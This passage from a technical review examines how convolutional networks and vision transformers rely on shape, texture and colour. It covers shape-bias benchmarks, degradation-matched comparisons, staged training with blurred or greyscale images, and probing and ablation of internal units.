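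The usual scoring also considers only the 16 categories in the test, although the networks choose among 1,000. If a network's best guess is "rabbit", which is not one of the 16, and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues report average accuracies for convolutional networks under both rules. With all 1,000 categories, the networks' answers matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With only the 16 categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one, for the same networks and images.

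The replacement dataset, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 categories and shows shape and texture in separate images. Ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, appear as white contours on black. For the other ten, which have a distinctive surface, such as strawberries, the images are made of patches cut from inside the object and rearranged. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, while convolutional networks averaged 46% and 63%.

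The score for each cue is the mean reciprocal rank:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the rank the network gives the correct category, among all categories, for image i. Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 on three images give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images.

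No image in REFINED-BIAS contains conflicting shape and texture cues, and the two cues are tested on different objects. A value of 0.49 therefore means that the network recognises objects such as hourglasses from their contours about as well as it recognises objects such as strawberries from surface patches. This shows that each cue can be enough for suitable objects, but not which one, if either, the network relies on more in an ordinary photograph that has both.

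Kim and colleagues tested their benchmark on 32 differently trained versions of ResNet-50. Four kinds of training that should encourage the use of shape all raised the measured shape preference, whereas with the older images the change was statistically significant for only two of them. This supports the benchmark only if all four kinds of training do encourage the use of shape. The result also depends on the choice of categories, since none of the four changes was significant when the researchers used objects without a distinctive shape or texture.

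They also compared convolutional networks of different designs. Networks whose units take in a larger area of the image were more sensitive to shape (a rank correlation of 0.94), and those whose units take in a smaller area were more sensitive to texture (0.91). The networks differ in other ways too, so the size of this area may not be the cause.

### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues question the 2025 study's main comparison. A network may lose more accuracy under patch shuffle than under smoothing because it relies more on shape, or because patch shuffle destroys more of what distinguishes the categories. The four image measures can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because moving a photograph five pixels to one side sharply lowers both measures of shape, although the object is as recognisable as before.

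They address this with the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much an alteration blurs the boundaries between categories. They shrink every image to 128 × 128 pixels and describe it with wavelets, which record how much detail of each size there is in each region of the image. They use the 800 unaltered photographs to calculate the 15 directions in this description that best separate the 16 categories. They then place each altered image in the 15-dimensional space that these directions define.

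Separability is J = S_B/S_W. The between-class scatter S_B adds up, over all images, the squared distance from the image's category average to the overall average. The within-class scatter S_W adds up the squared distance from each image to its own category average. The index is

SDI = 1 − J(altered)/J(clean)

If two cat images are at positions 1 and 3 on a line and two truck images are at 7 and 9, the category averages are 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5, so S_B = 4 × 3² = 36. Each image is 1 away from its category average, so S_W = 4 and J = S_B/S_W = 9. If blur moves the cats to 2 and 4 and the trucks to 6 and 8, the category averages become 3 and 7. S_B falls to 4 × 2² = 16 and S_W is still 4, so J = 4. The SDI is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56, which means the images have lost 56% of their measured separability.

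The researchers used Gaussian blur to suppress texture and grid distortion to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. Grid distortion bends the picture smoothly, as if it were printed on rubber and pulled in different directions. At equal SDI, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the 2025 result.

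### What caused the reversal?

It would be natural to credit the matching, but the study also replaced the alterations. Burgert and colleagues had used patch shuffle and the bilateral filter for their main results, and Jiang and colleagues used grid distortion and blur. The newer study also reports accuracy at one fixed setting of each alteration, before any matching:

| Accuracy retained (%) | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion |
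|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1 | 72.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4 | 74.5 |
| EfficientNet | 75.5 | 72.7 |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5 | 70.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0 | 72.1 |

Four of the five networks did worse under blur even before matching. Matching changed the order only for EfficientNet, so something else must have caused most of the reversal.

The difference probably comes from the new way of breaking shape. ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle in one study and 72% after grid distortion in the other. Grid distortion bends a wheel but leaves its rim unbroken and adds no seams, so local structure largely survives. This is true even though grid distortion is no gentler by the usual measures. It cut the gradient correlation to 0.015, compared with 0.147 for the shuffle, and edge similarity was about the same for both. The switch from the bilateral filter to blur probably contributed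 less, since Burgert and colleagues had also tried blur in their comparison of everyday, medical and satellite images and found much the same pattern. However, blur softens outlines as well as surfaces, so a drop in accuracy under blur is not due to lost texture alone.

To isolate the effect of matching, an experimenter would have to keep patch shuffle and the bilateral filter and equalise only their strengths. Jiang and colleagues had a good reason to replace patch shuffle, because of how its seams affect ResNet-50, but their replacement tests whether networks tolerate bent parts rather than whether they need unbroken ones.

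SDI may also not be a fair common scale. The researchers fitted the space on the same 800 photographs they later altered, and kept up to 512 dimensions before looking for the directions that separate the categories. With so many dimensions and so few images, some directions will separate the categories by chance. Even with randomly assigned labels, an unregularized fit in all 512 dimensions would give J ≈ 1.9 on the fitted photographs, against about 0.02 on new ones. Some of the "category information" that an alteration destroys may therefore be chance patterns in these images, and blur and bending may not destroy such patterns at the same rate. Fitting the space on other photographs would remove this problem.

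The wavelet description is also handcrafted, and a network may use information that the description barely captures, or ignore information that it weights heavily. Two alterations with the same SDI could therefore remove very different amounts of the information a network can use. Jiang and colleagues got broadly consistent results with three other measures of separability, and they state that their conclusions depend on the alterations, models, dataset and feature space.

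People's accuracy gives another rough measure of how severe each alteration is. In the 2025 study, people kept 0.97 of their accuracy under the coarse 3 × 3 shuffle and 0.98 under the bilateral filter. The basic ResNet-50 kept 0.83 and 0.80, a difference too small to show whether it relied more on shape or on texture. With modern training it kept 0.94 and 0.87, which suggests slightly more reliance on texture. The 6 × 6 shuffle that produced the 0.28 also reduced people to 0.76, so it was a much harsher test than the smoothing. This measure is also crude, because people were close to perfect under both of the milder alterations, and harder photographs might reveal a difference between the two.

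The July 2026 study therefore supports the limited claim that these five networks tolerate smooth bending better than blur. It also gives good reason to distrust any ranking of cues based on alterations of unequal strength, including the 2025 ranking. Neither study shows that convolutional networks in general rely more on one cue than the other.

### Vision transformers

When shape and texture conflict, vision transformers usually seem to rely more on shape than convolutional networks do. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports a higher shape bias for ViT than for traditional convolutional networks. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) finds the same in a comparison with ConvNeXt, although the gap was marginal when both kinds of network were trained on captioned images, as CLIP was. It also cites a shape bias of 87% for a transformer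 with 22 billion weights.

Models that answer questions about images fall in between. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, compared with 96% for people. All these figures come from images with conflicting cues, so the faults that Kim and colleagues describe apply to them too. Versions of CLIP showed a clear preference for shape on REFINED-BIAS, which tests with the older images had mostly failed to detect.

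Transformers have a smaller and less consistent advantage when cues are removed. In the 2025 study, ViT had nearly the same profile as the ResNet-50 with modern training, and both differed greatly from the ResNet-50 with basic training. CLIP came closest to people on every alteration except greyscale, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, five transformers kept an average of 84% of their accuracy under both blur and grid distortion, while five convolutional networks kept 68% under blur and 72% under grid distortion. When compared at equal SDI, the transformers did better at most levels of blur, but the two groups performed similarly under grid distortion until the damage was severe.

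The researchers also used the networks' internal activity to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. Altering the images given to the networks made the predictions less accurate, but again the drop was smaller for transformers. Transformers are therefore more stable in their internal activity as well as in their final answers.

None of this isolates the effect of architecture. The transformers in the 2025 study had about 87 million weights, three times as many as most of the convolutional networks, and CLIP had trained on 400 million captioned images. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that recent transformers can separate an object from its background by shape, and that several still do so when the textures are random. This held for models trained with labels, without labels and with captions, so no single kind of training seems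 necessary. The study does not rule out that these models also use texture when it is available.

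## What happens when images are altered during only part of training?

The images a network learns from affect how much it relies on shape, texture or colour, and the order of those images may matter too. To test this, researchers alter the images for part of the training, show ordinary ones for the rest, and compare the trained network with others that followed a different schedule. Using this method, Park and colleagues found that training a network on random textures first made it far better at recognising shapes. A conference abstract, *Training with degraded data for debiased representation in neural networks*, reports that showing networks degraded images early in training made them rely less on misleading cues.

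If the alteration is greyscale and can cover either half of the training, there are four schedules:

| Schedule | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | Colour | Colour |
| Grey only | Grey | Grey |
| Grey first | Grey | Colour |
| Colour first | Colour | Grey |

Comparing the grey-first network with the colour-first network is a better test of whether order matters than comparing it with the colour-only network, because the first two were trained on the same images equally often. If the grey-first network does better than the colour-only network on grey test images, the reason may be that the colour-only network was never trained on grey images. The colour-first network spent the second half of its training on grey images, which gives it an advantage on them. If the grey-first network still does better on grey images, its early training must have had a lasting effect.

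### Early blur can do lasting damage

Kittens deprived of sight in one eye early in life can have lasting poor vision in that eye, but the same deprivation later does much less harm. Biologists call this sensitive stage a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for one in convolutional networks in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 and blurred the images for the first part of training by shrinking them from 32 to 8 pixels wide and enlarging them again. They then trained the network on sharp images for another 160 epochs, or passes through the training set. A control network trained only on sharp images, for 160 epochs. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the first network's final error rate was up to three times the control's, even though it had trained for longer overall.

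Achille and colleagues blurred the images for 40 epochs, starting at different points in training, to find when the network was most sensitive. The damage peaked at around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and blur introduced much later had little or no effect.

Other alterations did less harm than blur. Networks recovered fully from a period of upside-down images or scrambled labels, while replacing every image with random noise did some lasting damage. The researchers suggest that blur is worse than noise because a network learns from it that photographs have no fine detail, whereas it learns nothing about photographs from noise. Upside-down photographs still contain fine detail, so filters learned from them remain useful.

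The critical period might result from the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment. Researchers usually lower this rate as training goes on, so a network that first receives sharp images late in training may be changing too slowly to adapt. Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed learning rate, and the critical period lasted longer but did not disappear. They also found a critical period in ResNet-18 and in a network without convolutions trained to recognize handwritten digits.

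They then measured how sensitive the network's answers were to its weights, using the trace of the Fisher information matrix:

tr(F) = E‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖²

Here p_w(y|x) is the probability that a network with weights w gives answer y to image x. The gradient ∇_w measures how fast the logarithm of that probability changes with each weight. E averages the gradient's squared length over the images and answers drawn from the network's own probabilities. The trace rose steeply early in training and fell once accuracy levelled off, and sensitivity to blur followed much the same curve.

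The middle layers had the highest values in a network trained only on sharp images, while the top layer did in one trained on blurred images. If the blur ended early, the middle layers came to have the highest values again, but if it ended late, the pattern hardly changed. Achille and colleagues conclude that the network loses its ability to reorganise. The match between the two curves suggests that this loss causes the critical period, but doesn't establish it, because many things change fastest early in training.

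### Starting with blurred grey images

Early blur might also have a lasting benefit. Newborns have blurred vision and see little colour. In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) proposed that this helps to produce two groups of cells in the visual system. Magnocellular cells respond to coarse patterns and mostly ignore colour, while parvocellular cells respond to finer detail and most respond to colour.

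The experiment compared two ways of training AlexNet on ImageNet. The standard network trained on sharp colour images for 200 epochs. The staged network trained on blurred grey images for 100 epochs, then on sharp colour ones for another 100. Each version was trained five times from different random weights. Both used 48 larger first-layer filters instead of AlexNet's usual 96, so that the filters could be measured more precisely.

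The blur (σ = 4 on images 227 pixels wide) was milder than in the critical-period experiment, which shrank images to 8 pixels wide. The blur halves the strength of patterns with about 11 cycles per image, while an image 8 pixels wide cannot contain patterns with more than 4 cycles.

To measure a filter's sensitivity to colour, the researchers compared its red, green and blue weights at each pixel:

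x = R − (G + B)/2, y = (√3/2)(G − B), m = √(x² + y²)

Equal weights give m = 0, while weights of 1, −1 and 0 give 1.73. A filter's score is the average of m over its 48 most colourful pixels, about a tenth of the total. Its spatial frequency is the average of the frequencies it contains, weighted by their strength.

The staged network's filters were less sensitive to colour and fine detail than the standard network's, even after 100 epochs of training on sharp colour images. Many were both coarse and nearly colourless, like magnocellular cells. The standard network had no such group, and its few colourless filters tended to respond to fine detail.

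On images with conflicting shape and texture, the staged network chose the shape much more often than the standard network did. Vogelsang and colleagues then removed first-layer filters, starting with the least colour-sensitive. Removing less than 25% of them (fewer than 12 filters) eliminated the staged network's preference for shape. Removing the same share of the most colour-sensitive filters had no comparable effect. The type of filter removed mattered less in the standard network.

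The least colour-sensitive filters evidently support the preference for shape, but they may not specialise in it. Removing them also reduced the staged network's accuracy on ordinary photographs more than removing the most colour-sensitive filters did. If a network were so badly damaged that its answers were random, they would match the shape and the texture equally often, so some of the lost preference may reflect general damage.

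The staged network's activity also changed less when colour was removed. The researchers recorded each unit's activity for 3,000 photographs in colour and in grey, and correlated the two. The correlations tended to be higher in the staged network in every layer, as did those between sharp and blurred versions of images. They measure how stable the network's activity is, which may not reflect how accurately it classifies grey images.

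Less training on sharp colour images cannot explain the results. In one variation, the staged network trained for 100 epochs on blurred grey images and then for 200 on sharp colour images, as many as the standard network had, and the results were similar. They were also similar with AlexNet's normal filters, with a falling learning rate, and when colour was introduced before sharpness. But none of these staged networks saw the sharp images first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of seeing blurred grey images at all. Every version also changed both blur and colour.

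### Does the order matter, or only the variety?

An earlier study by the same group, *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (2024), did reverse the order, but only for colour. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues trained separate copies of AlexNet on grey images then colour ones, on colour images only, and on colour images then grey ones. According to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*, the grey-first network recognised both kinds of image well. The colour-first network did worse on grey images even though it had seen them most recently, which is good evidence that order matters.

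*Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha, 2025) trained AlexNet on all four schedules in separate greyscale and blur experiments, with three 100-epoch runs per condition. In the blur experiment, starting with altered images again gave the best results across blurred and sharp images, though the network still did much worse on the blurred ones. In the colour experiment, the grey-first network was more accurate than the colour-only and colour-first ones, but a network trained only on grey images also did well on both grey and colour images. Learning to recognise objects without colour may therefore matter more than the later switch to colour.

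They mainly wanted to know whether early filters would survive better if the network became less able to change, so they lowered the learning rate to a tenth or a hundredth of its starting value after epoch 50, when training on ordinary images began. The staged networks improved mainly on altered images, by at most 6 percentage points. Some of this improvement was probably a general benefit of lowering the learning rate, because networks on the other schedules improved a little too. The gains were smaller in a ResNet.

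In the colour experiment, 86 of the 96 first-layer filters stayed less colourful with the lower learning rate than with a constant one. In the blur experiment, 57 of 96 stayed coarser, not far above the 48 expected if the learning rate made no difference. Vogelsang and colleagues also found that early layers settled sooner than later ones even at a constant learning rate, which may be why slowing the early layers further achieved so little.

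Networks learn to recognise altered images better when trained on them throughout than when trained on them only at the start, at least for blur. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) trained AlexNet on 16 everyday categories for 60 epochs, with eight runs per condition. A network trained on images that gradually sharpened over the first 40 epochs tolerated blur hardly better than one trained only on sharp images. A network trained on half blurred and half sharp images throughout recognised images across a wide range of blur about as well as people did.

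Even the mixed training did not make the network recognise objects as people do. Yoshihara and colleagues cut photographs into square tiles and either jumbled the tiles, as in patch shuffle, or covered every other tile in grey, which preserves the overall arrangement. In earlier work with these alterations, jumbling had impaired recognition about equally in people and a network, but the grey tiles had impaired it much more in the network than in people. Neither kind of blur training improved accuracy on images with grey tiles. Both slightly increased the network's preference for shape, the mixed training more than the gradual training, but the preference remained far weaker than in people.

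Tolerance of blur also transferred poorly between categories. When the researchers left one category's blurred images out of the mixed training, the network recognised only 19% of blurred images in that category, compared with 78% in the others. When they did this for half of the categories, it recognised 5% in those categories, where guessing would give about 6%, and 87% in the others. The network apparently learned what particular objects look like when blurred more than it learned to ignore blur.

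### Separating blur, colour and contrast

Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, varied blur and colour separately. They trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has over 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Some networks were trained only on sharp images. For others, the blur started at σ = 5 and disappeared over the first 50 of 300 epochs, either at a steady rate or quickly at first and then more slowly. They ran each of these three schedules ten times with colour images throughout and ten times with greyscale images throughout, so only the blur was temporary.

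Averaged over the colour and grey networks, the blur schedule had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.11), but its effect depended on colour (p < 0.0001). For the grey networks, both schedules with early blur led to higher accuracy than using sharp images throughout. For the colour networks, early blur brought little benefit, and all three schedules had reached roughly the same accuracy by epoch 50.

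Blurring images early in training helped networks learn from grey images but made little difference with colour images. Testing only one kind of image would have missed this difference, and averaging the results would have hidden the benefit for grey images. Jinsi and colleagues suggest that networks with access to colour depend less on shape and texture, so they gain less from blur that emphasises coarse shape. The researchers did not test which cues the networks used.

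The grey networks kept their advantage after further training on sharp ImageNet photographs, and the advantage extended to narrow categories such as breeds of dog. But the benefit depended on the training settings. The researchers chose 50 epochs of blur because it gave the most robust results in pilot tests, and they kept the learning rate constant because all the networks performed similarly when the rate changed during training. Early blur may therefore do little for a network whose training is already well tuned.

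The scoring could also have hidden a small benefit of early blur with colour images. The main analysis averaged accuracy over all of training, and during the first 50 epochs the researchers tested each network on images as blurred as its current training images. For the networks with early blur, a sixth of the testing therefore used images that were probably harder.

Contrast may matter more than either blur or colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, used measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to plan a network's training. Images gradually became sharper and more colourful, and faint patterns that were missing at first gradually appeared. To find out which change mattered, the researchers trained ResNet-50 with every combination of the three. These are some of the resulting shape preferences,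 measured as shape bias:

| What improved during training | Shape preference |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary images throughout) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Each figure comes from one network, so the difference between 0.41 and 0.44 could be due to chance, but the jump to 0.73 is much larger. Strong patterns tend to mark an object's overall structure, while faint ones contain more of its texture. Removing the faint ones early in training may therefore discourage a network from learning texture.

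Sharpness and colour had a smaller effect here than the AlexNet experiment would suggest. One reason may be that the altered phase was shorter. Children's acuity improves until around age three, and at two months per epoch that covers only the first 18 of 150 epochs, whereas half of AlexNet's training used blurred grey images.

Lu and colleagues also shuffled the stages of development, so that a network was trained on the same levels of sharpness, colour and contrast in random order. From a simulated age of about 20 months, its preference for shape was markedly weaker than with the natural order. In Yoshihara and colleagues' experiment, which altered only blur, mixed training increased the preference for shape more than gradual sharpening did. Because of this difference in what was altered, the two results can both be right, but neither supports a general rule that degraded images should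 come first.

The full schedule increased the preference for shape in all nine network designs tested, including vision transformers, so the effect isn't limited to older networks such as AlexNet. The schedule can reduce accuracy. On the full ecoset, a version with a shape preference of 0.83 was 4.3 percentage points less accurate than the standard network, but a milder version with a preference of 0.70 was 2 points more accurate.

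### Children treated for cataracts

The 2024 study of grey-first training began with children in India who were born blind with cataracts and gained sight through surgery years later. Because their eyes had already matured, they saw colour well almost immediately and skipped the newborn's phase of nearly colourless vision. Vogelsang and colleagues tested ten of them months or years after surgery. Removing colour from pictures made these children much worse at recognising objects, but made no difference to normally sighted children of the same age. The AlexNet trained only on colour images also did poorly on grey ones, and the study used it as a model of the treated children.

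The difference between the groups may depend on the measure used. Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, point out that some normally sighted children scored close to 100%, which left little room for colour to help. They reanalysed the data using log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of correct answers. A rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. On this scale, they found no evidence that the treated children relied more on colour. The data were 3 to 33 times as probable under a model with no group difference as under a model with one, depending on the starting assumptions.

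Henrik Singmann, who refereed Wallis and Martin's reanalysis, argued that neither scale is clearly the right one, and Wallis and Martin accept that the conclusion depends on which scale is used. The order of testing is another concern. The Hindu's *Brains that don’t see in greyscale first over-rely on colours* (2024) reports that participants saw the grey pictures before the coloured ones. Practice may have raised their scores in colour, and participants already scoring near 100% had little room to improve.

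The reanalysis does not affect the results for networks, but it weakens the argument that children and networks develop in the same way. The comparison was already inexact. The treated children had spent years without normal sight, which could have affected their vision in other ways, while the colour-only network started from random weights. Networks also learn from more than a million labelled photographs, whereas infants learn mostly without labels. Half a training run in grey also does not correspond to the few months in which a baby sees little colour.

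### Testing a network while it learns

Comparing finished networks can establish that early images had a lasting effect, but not what happened in between. For that, researchers can save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and test each copy on altered images. Suppose three grey-first networks all classify 50% of grey images correctly at the end of training. These invented figures show how they might have got there:

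| Network | Just before colour images arrive | Five epochs later | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 65% | 57% | 50% |
| C | 65% | 25% | 50% |

Network A kept what it had learned from grey images, and B gradually lost some of it. C lost most of its ability to recognise grey images as soon as training on colour images began, then regained much of it as that training continued. C's final score is the same as A's, even though C did not keep its early skill throughout.

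Lu and colleagues tracked a related measure, the preference for shape, in three runs of their developmental training. This preference was already strong at a simulated age of about 20 months (epoch 10) and stayed fairly stable as training continued with later images. The standard network preferred texture throughout. However, preference for shape does not measure how well the developmentally trained network could recognise objects without texture at each stage.

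Wang and colleagues came closer to an ablation test at checkpoints by tracking a network's accuracy on low-pass-filtered images during ordinary training. To apply the same test to staged training, researchers would need to save copies of the network most often in the first few epochs and just after the images change, when the network is likely to change fastest. They would also need to test each copy on ordinary images, because an early copy may have little accuracy to lose. Just before the switch to colour, a network trained on grey images has not yet seen colour photographs, so a low score on them may reflect distribution shift.

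## How do image ablations connect to what happens inside a network?

If a network does worse on grey images, it may have relied on colour, but the drop in performance does not show which parts of the network carried the colour information or what they did with it. Finding out requires examining the network's internal activity, which may contain colour information that has no effect on the answer. Two networks that both use colour may also compute with it differently.

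Researchers have a method for each of these possibilities. To find out whether information is present, they train a linear probe to predict a property, such as colour, from the frozen network's activity. Image ablation tests whether the answers depend on a property of the picture. Unit ablation tests whether they depend on a particular part of the network, which gives some evidence of how the network computes them. Three invented networks show how the results can differ:

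| Network | Can a probe read colour? | Grey images | One colour unit switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains colour but doesn't use it | Yes | No drop | No drop |
| Uses colour through one unit | Yes | Large drop | Large drop |
| Uses colour through twenty similar units | Yes | Large drop | Hardly any drop |

The first case is common enough that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, warns that a probe may pick up information left over from earlier processing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this in language models. Switching off features that both the probe and the model used changed the output far more often than switching off the same number of features that only the probe used.

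A probe can also miss information that matters. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a blank background, which it learned to do perfectly. The network represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers, called a token, and has a summary token that determines the answer. They used a method called activation patching, in which they ran the network on two images, copied a token from one run into the other and let the second run continue.

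In the middle layers, they copied the token of a shape that appeared in both images. Copying it from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, although a probe could not read the count accurately from such tokens. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from them with over 90% accuracy, but copying them no longer changed the answer, apparently because the network had stopped passing information from these tokens to the summary token.

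### Shape in networks that prefer texture

Networks that classify images by texture rather than shape still contain a lot of information about shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes probes trained on images like the cat with an elephant's skin. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, a probe identified the shape more accurately than the texture (77.9% against 65.6%), even though AlexNet itself classifies such images by texture more often. In ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Probes identified shape less accurately in AlexNet's final layers, which suggests that these layers discard some of the information about it.

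In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested whether a frozen ResNet-50 contained enough information to reconstruct an object's silhouette. They trained a small read-out of one or three convolutional layers to mark which pixels belonged to an object, and scored it by the percentage overlap between the predicted and true areas.

| ResNet-50 | One-layer read-out | Three-layer read-out |
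|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, frozen | 70.6 | 79.8 |
| Trained together with the read-out | 80.2 | 82.2 |

The frozen ImageNet network closed 90% of the gap between the random network and the fully trained one with a three-layer read-out, and 70% with a one-layer read-out. A larger read-out can do more of the processing itself, so these scores measure what a particular read-out can extract rather than a fixed amount of shape information.

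Islam and colleagues also estimated how many units respond to each cue by comparing every unit's activity on pairs of images that shared either a shape or a texture. Of the 2,048 units in the last stage, they assigned 349 to shape and 692 to texture. In a network trained on repainted images, they assigned 536 to shape and 477 to texture.

These counts fit the networks' preferences, but the evidence that the units have separate functions is weaker. In the network trained on repainted images, removing the 100 units most specific to shape lowered the read-out's score for labelling each pixel by category from 53.7 to 37.1. Removing 100 texture units lowered it to 39.2, and removing 100 units assigned to neither cue lowered it to 37.3, almost the same as for shape. The test also measured what the read-out needed rather than what the network used to classify images. The study therefore establishes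 that shape information is present, but the claim that an ordinary ResNet-50 makes little use of it rests on images with conflicting cues, which measure preference rather than reliance.

### The usual colour of a grey banana

Colour categories can also emerge in a network trained only to recognise objects. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) added a new output layer to a frozen ResNet-18. They trained that layer to classify words by their colour, using a few narrow bands of hue, and then tested it on all hues. When they shifted the training bands, the borders between colours stayed in roughly the same places and divided the hues into about seven categories.

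A network trained on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from artificial ones did not divide the hues in such a human-like way. De Vries and colleagues infer that the colour categories help with object recognition, but they did not test whether disrupting the categories made recognition worse. The experiment therefore shows that the training task affects how a network represents colour, but not that the network's answers depend on these categories.

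A probe can often identify an object's usual colour even when the photograph is grey. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* trained probes on five frozen vision transformers, using photographs of 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten usual colours. In each network's best layer, the probe was right for 40–44% of objects in grey, compared with 76–82% in colour. Always answering "white", the most common colour, would be right 14% of the time.

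Several controls make trivial explanations less likely:

- Yellow objects tend to look lighter than brown ones in grey, so the researchers evened out the distribution of brightness in each image. This lowered the score for one network, DINOv2, from 48.6% to 43.8%, so brightness had provided some of the evidence but not most of it.
- They tested each probe only on kinds of object that it had not encountered in training. A probe could not simply learn that bananas are yellow.
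- They used pairs of photographs in which the same object had its usual colour or an artificial one, and turned both grey. Probes could no longer identify the artificial colour, but they identified the usual colour in both versions.

The most likely source is the object's identity. In the later layers of four of the five networks, about 55–65% of the colour probe's outputs matched the usual colour of the object that a second probe identified. A new kind of object may also resemble familiar ones of the same colour, as a lime resembles other green fruit.

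Greyscale conversion therefore removes the colours from a picture, but a network can still infer some of them. This does not invalidate greyscale tests, because an inferred colour comes entirely from what remains in the grey image and so adds no new evidence about the label. A network that infers "yellow" from a banana's outline already has the outline, and a grey picture of a pepper may not show whether it was red or green. But a network that does well on grey images may still represent colour internally. All five networks were transformers, so it is not yet known whether the result holds for convolutional networks.

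The same study gives an example of information that is present inside a network but doesn't reach its answer. A probe applied to the activity of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, identified the usual colour of 43.2% of the objects in grey photographs. When the researchers asked the model for each object's typical colour, only 4.1% of its answers were right. Some of the gap may come from how the model worded its answers.

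### Shuffled channels and colour-opponent units

In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) altered the training images and examined which units the networks developed, whereas probes and ablations usually examine a finished network. They looked for colour-opponent units, whose activity rises for some colours and falls for others. A simple example is a filter that subtracts green from red.

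Their networks had two convolutional layers, followed by up to four more and a classifier. The second layer had between 1 and 32 filters. Varying the number of filters and extra layers gave 30 designs. They trained each design three times on ImageNet and ten times on each of the other kinds of image, for a total of 2,490 networks. The main experiments used CIFAR-10.

To classify a unit, they compared its baseline response to a black image with its responses to plain images in 360 hues. A unit counted as colour-opponent if at least one hue raised its response above the baseline and another lowered it below. They tested for spatial opponency in the same way, with grey striped patterns at different angles, widths and positions.

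When the second layer had only one filter, that filter was nearly always colour-opponent. In wider layers, up to half of the units were not colour-opponent. Untrained networks with random weights had no opponent units of either kind, so training must have produced them.

Harris and colleagues then trained networks on images with randomly shuffled colour channels. The "vast majority" of the colour-opponent units disappeared, while spatially opponent units remained. This may be because shuffling changes the differences between channels but not their sum. For the strawberry pixel (200, 30, 40), a filter that subtracts the second channel from the first gives 170, −170, 160, −160, 10 or −10, depending on the channel order. These values average zero, and the output no longer indicates that the strawberry is red. A filter that adds the three channels always gives 270.

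The comparison with greyscale training is less complete. Networks trained on grey images developed spatially opponent units in much the same layers as networks trained in colour, but Harris and colleagues did not report testing the grey-trained networks for colour opponency. A lack of colour-opponent units would be unsurprising, because grey images contain no colours for a network to compare. Shuffled images are more informative because they still contain three different channels. Shuffling removes the consistent link between a channel's position and its colour, and without that link most colour-opponent units do not develop.

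The networks trained on shuffled channels were generally less accurate than those trained in colour, and sometimes less accurate than those trained in grey. Missing information probably doesn't explain why they sometimes did worse than the grey networks, since a network could average the three channels to get a grey image. The random colour changes may have made the task harder to learn in the 20 epochs of training.

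Other alterations also changed the units. When Harris and colleagues rotated every hue by 90 degrees, the colours that activated units most strongly shifted too. Networks trained on house numbers, where colour matters little, had fewer colour-opponent units. Training on images cut into shuffled squares was meant to remove spatial opponency, but it reduced spatially opponent and colour-opponent units about equally, which shows that an alteration aimed at one property can affect the units for another.

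These experiments connect a property of the training images to a learned structure, at least in small networks. The versions trained on ImageNet reached only 5–20% accuracy. Harris and colleagues did not switch off the opponent units, so the experiments do not show that a colour-trained network needs them to classify images. The definition of an opponent unit sets no minimum size for the rise or fall, so some units may count as opponent even though they barely respond to colour.

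### Does a selective unit matter more?

It seems natural to assume that a unit that responds strongly to one category is important for recognising images. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by calculating

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

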